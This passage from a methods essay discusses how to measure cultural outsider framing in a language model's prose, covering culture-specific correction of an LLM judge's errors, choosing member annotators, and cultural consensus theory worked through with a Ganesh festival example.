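If the judge is equally accurate for both cities, the real gap is 57 points, and the judge's errors reduce it to the observed 40. If its specificity for Mumbai is only 0.6, the real gap is 36 points, slightly smaller than observed. Unequal errors could even create a gap where none exists. If the true rate were 14% in both cities, this judge would report 20% for Munich and 46% for Mumbai.

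*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found differences of this size in how programs detect emotions in tweets from Los Angeles. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular program, wrongly reported anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those with many features of African American Vernacular English, so its specificity fell from 0.75 to 0.40.

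A test should measure the judge's errors separately for each culture, so Mumbai and Munich each need their own labelled texts. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of texts changes, but only if the judge's errors depend on nothing except the true label. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the same error rates are used for two models answering exam questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models could make the better model look worse, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to cultures.

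Estimating the judge's error rates also takes many labelled texts. Suppose the judge labels 400 texts per city, and residents label 100 outsider texts and 100 others for each city to estimate its error rates. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points for Munich's 14%. It is about 20 points for Mumbai's 50%, because the judge's quality score there is only 0.4 and the formula divides by that score. The 95% interval for the 36-point gap would then run from about 14 to 57 points. With ten labelled texts per country, as in InsideOut, the margin would cover most of the scale.

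The labelled texts used to check the judge should come from the model under test. Testing the judge on texts written by people can show that it is unreliable, but its error rate on guidebooks may differ from its error rate on a chatbot's prose.

### Members and non-members as annotators

The correction assumes that the human labels are correct, so the choice of labelers matters. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviews how researchers check measurements made with language models. Most often, researchers compare the measurements with human labels, but some use the output of other programs whose accuracy is unknown. In the festival test, residents have to supply the labels because the question is about what residents know.

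Evidence from emotion labeling supports using group members as annotators where their knowledge matters. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares annotators' labels with the emotions the writers reported. Annotators from the writer's own group matched those reports better than outsiders did. This is unusually good evidence because the writers' reports are a standard independent of both sets of annotators.

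For tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English, Dorn and colleagues used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak it. Profanity influenced those three less than it influenced the nine other annotators and the programs. An outsider may also hear "You're a fool" as an insult when a member of the community hears banter. The researchers call their labels "silver" instead of gold because three people can't represent a whole community.

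Outsiders err in different directions for different groups. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), non-Asian annotators rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. No single adjustment to outsiders' labels would therefore work for every group.

Any two panels will disagree a little by chance, and *Multi3Hate* (2024) has a good control for this. Hate speech labels from different countries agreed on 74% of items on average, while two groups that randomly mixed annotators from all the countries agreed on 79%. Nationality helps to explain the five-point difference. For the United States and India, the difference was about 11 points.

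Members of a culture may also lack the particular knowledge that a label requires. *Do they mean 'us'?* (2024) labels references to "us" and "them" in comments by American football fans, whose teams the researchers knew. One comment mentioned Lambeau. To recognize this as a reference to the other team, an annotator had to know that Lambeau Field is the Green Bay Packers' stadium and that the Packers were the opponent. A Mumbai resident who has never been near an immersion procession may similarly miss references in a description of one.

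Members can disagree completely, too. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic annotators rated the cultural appropriateness of models' answers from 1 to 5. On each of the 50 most disputed answers, at least one annotator gave a 1 and another gave a 5. One of these answers, a story about a woman who splits her inheritance equally with her infant brother, got a 1 from two annotators and a 5 from a third. The researchers picked these answers because annotators disagreed about them, so the sample is weak evidence of how often members disagree this strongly. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes a similar point about reclaimed slurs and argues that comparing members with non-members hides differences among the members.

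### Whether members share one view

Anthropologists can test whether a group has a shared view before averaging its answers. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) wanted to estimate the answers to questions about a culture when the researcher doesn't know them and informants differ in how much they know. They reasoned that people who know the answers will agree with one another, while people who guess will agree only by chance.

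The model assumes that each question has one answer that holds for the whole group, that informants answer independently, and that any given informant is as likely to know the answer to one question as to another. That likelihood is the informant's competence, *D*. An informant who doesn't know the answer to a yes/no question guesses, and is right half the time.

Two informants are sure to give the same answer when both know it, which happens with probability *D*₁*D*₂. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time. The expected share of matching answers, *M*, is therefore

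$$M = D_1 D_2 + \frac{1 - D_1 D_2}{2}$$

which rearranges to

$$2M - 1 = D_1 D_2$$

Suppose three Dadar residents, Asha, Bala and Chetan, each consider 50 statements about the festival. For each statement, they say whether a newcomer from another part of Mumbai would need to be told it.

| Pair | Matching answers | Share | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha and Bala | 41 of 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
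| Asha and Chetan | 37 of 50 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Bala and Chetan | 33 of 50 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

The three products are enough to estimate each person's competence without knowing the right answers. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Asha's competence, 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.96, so her competence is about 0.98. Dividing the first two products by 0.98 gives about 0.65 for Bala and 0.49 for Chetan.

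The model then gives more weight to competent informants. If Asha says a newcomer would need to be told and the other two disagree, the model assigns a probability of about 88% to Asha being right. This is sensible if she knows the festival better than they do, but it would be a bad way to settle a difference of opinion.

With three informants, the three equations always have an exact solution for numbers like these, so solving them doesn't test whether the model fits. With more informants, there are more pairs than people (12 residents make 66 pairs), so a single set of competences may not explain all the matches. Researchers check the fit with eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern of agreement each underlying factor explains. Under the usual criteria, which Aunger (1999) sets out in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the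 second, average competence should be reasonably high, and nobody's competence should be negative.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71, a ratio of about five. Competences estimated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the correct answers. The method got 39 of the 40 answers right. It missed one about the star of the film *Spartacus* because consensus shows what a group believes, and most of the students had got that question wrong.

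The threshold of three is fairly lenient. Suppose 12 residents belong to two equal camps, and people give the same answer on 80% of statements within a camp and 65% across camps. The ratio of the eigenvalues is about three, so the group might just pass despite being plainly divided. Researchers should look at the table of matches as well as the ratio. They should also collect the answers before any group discussion like those in the workshops, since people who have talked to one another no longer answer independently.

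One of Aunger's more basic objections is that the result depends on whom the researcher asks. Using interviews with 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Aunger ran the analysis on different subsets of answers about which foods people avoid. The supposedly shared beliefs changed significantly from one subset to another. Samples of different sizes from one ethnic group varied almost as much as samples from different groups. Aunger concedes that some of these subsets broke the unwritten rules of the method.

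People can also agree without sharing a tradition. Some cultures class foods as "hot" or "cold" according to a theory of bodily humours. Americans have no such system, but in a study by Boster and Weller they sorted foods about as consistently as members of a culture that has one, apparently by thinking of spiciness and serving temperature. In other studies, people who did have such a tradition agreed too little to pass the test. Aunger's broadest complaint is that a single "true" culture is an idealisation that may describe few real people. He argues that researchers should report the whole distribution of beliefs.

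The objection about tradition matters least for the festival test, because the researchers only need to know whether residents agree about what a newcomer must be told, not why they agree. The sampling objection is more serious. The researchers can examine it by repeating the analysis without the youngest residents, or without those who don't celebrate. If the answers change, they have found a division in the neighbourhood that a single answer key would have hidden.

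The method can also treat a language model as one more informant. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) did this with ten language models and World Values Survey answers from ten countries. On religious values and corruption, the models' shared answers matched people's on at least 80% of questions, but the models agreed among themselves more strongly than people did. On happiness, in countries with little ethnic diversity, they matched on only 36% and agreed less than people did. Some of the models' agreement may be artificial, because the analysis counted each model's answers under six prompts as six respondents. The method also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is a poor fit for survey questions about values.

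The 50 statements about the festival are a better fit because they concern what residents already know. If a model's answers match the residents' but it still explains modaks to a newcomer from across the city, it has local knowledge but writes from an outsider's standpoint.

When members really hold different views, researchers can drop the assumption of a single answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends the model to several groups, each with its own shared answers. In Dadar, one group might be families who keep an idol at home, and another, neighbours who know the festival mainly for its drums and closed roads. The second group might learn something from a sentence on how a family says goodbye to its idol, while the first might not need it, so the researchers would report a separate outsider rate for each group.
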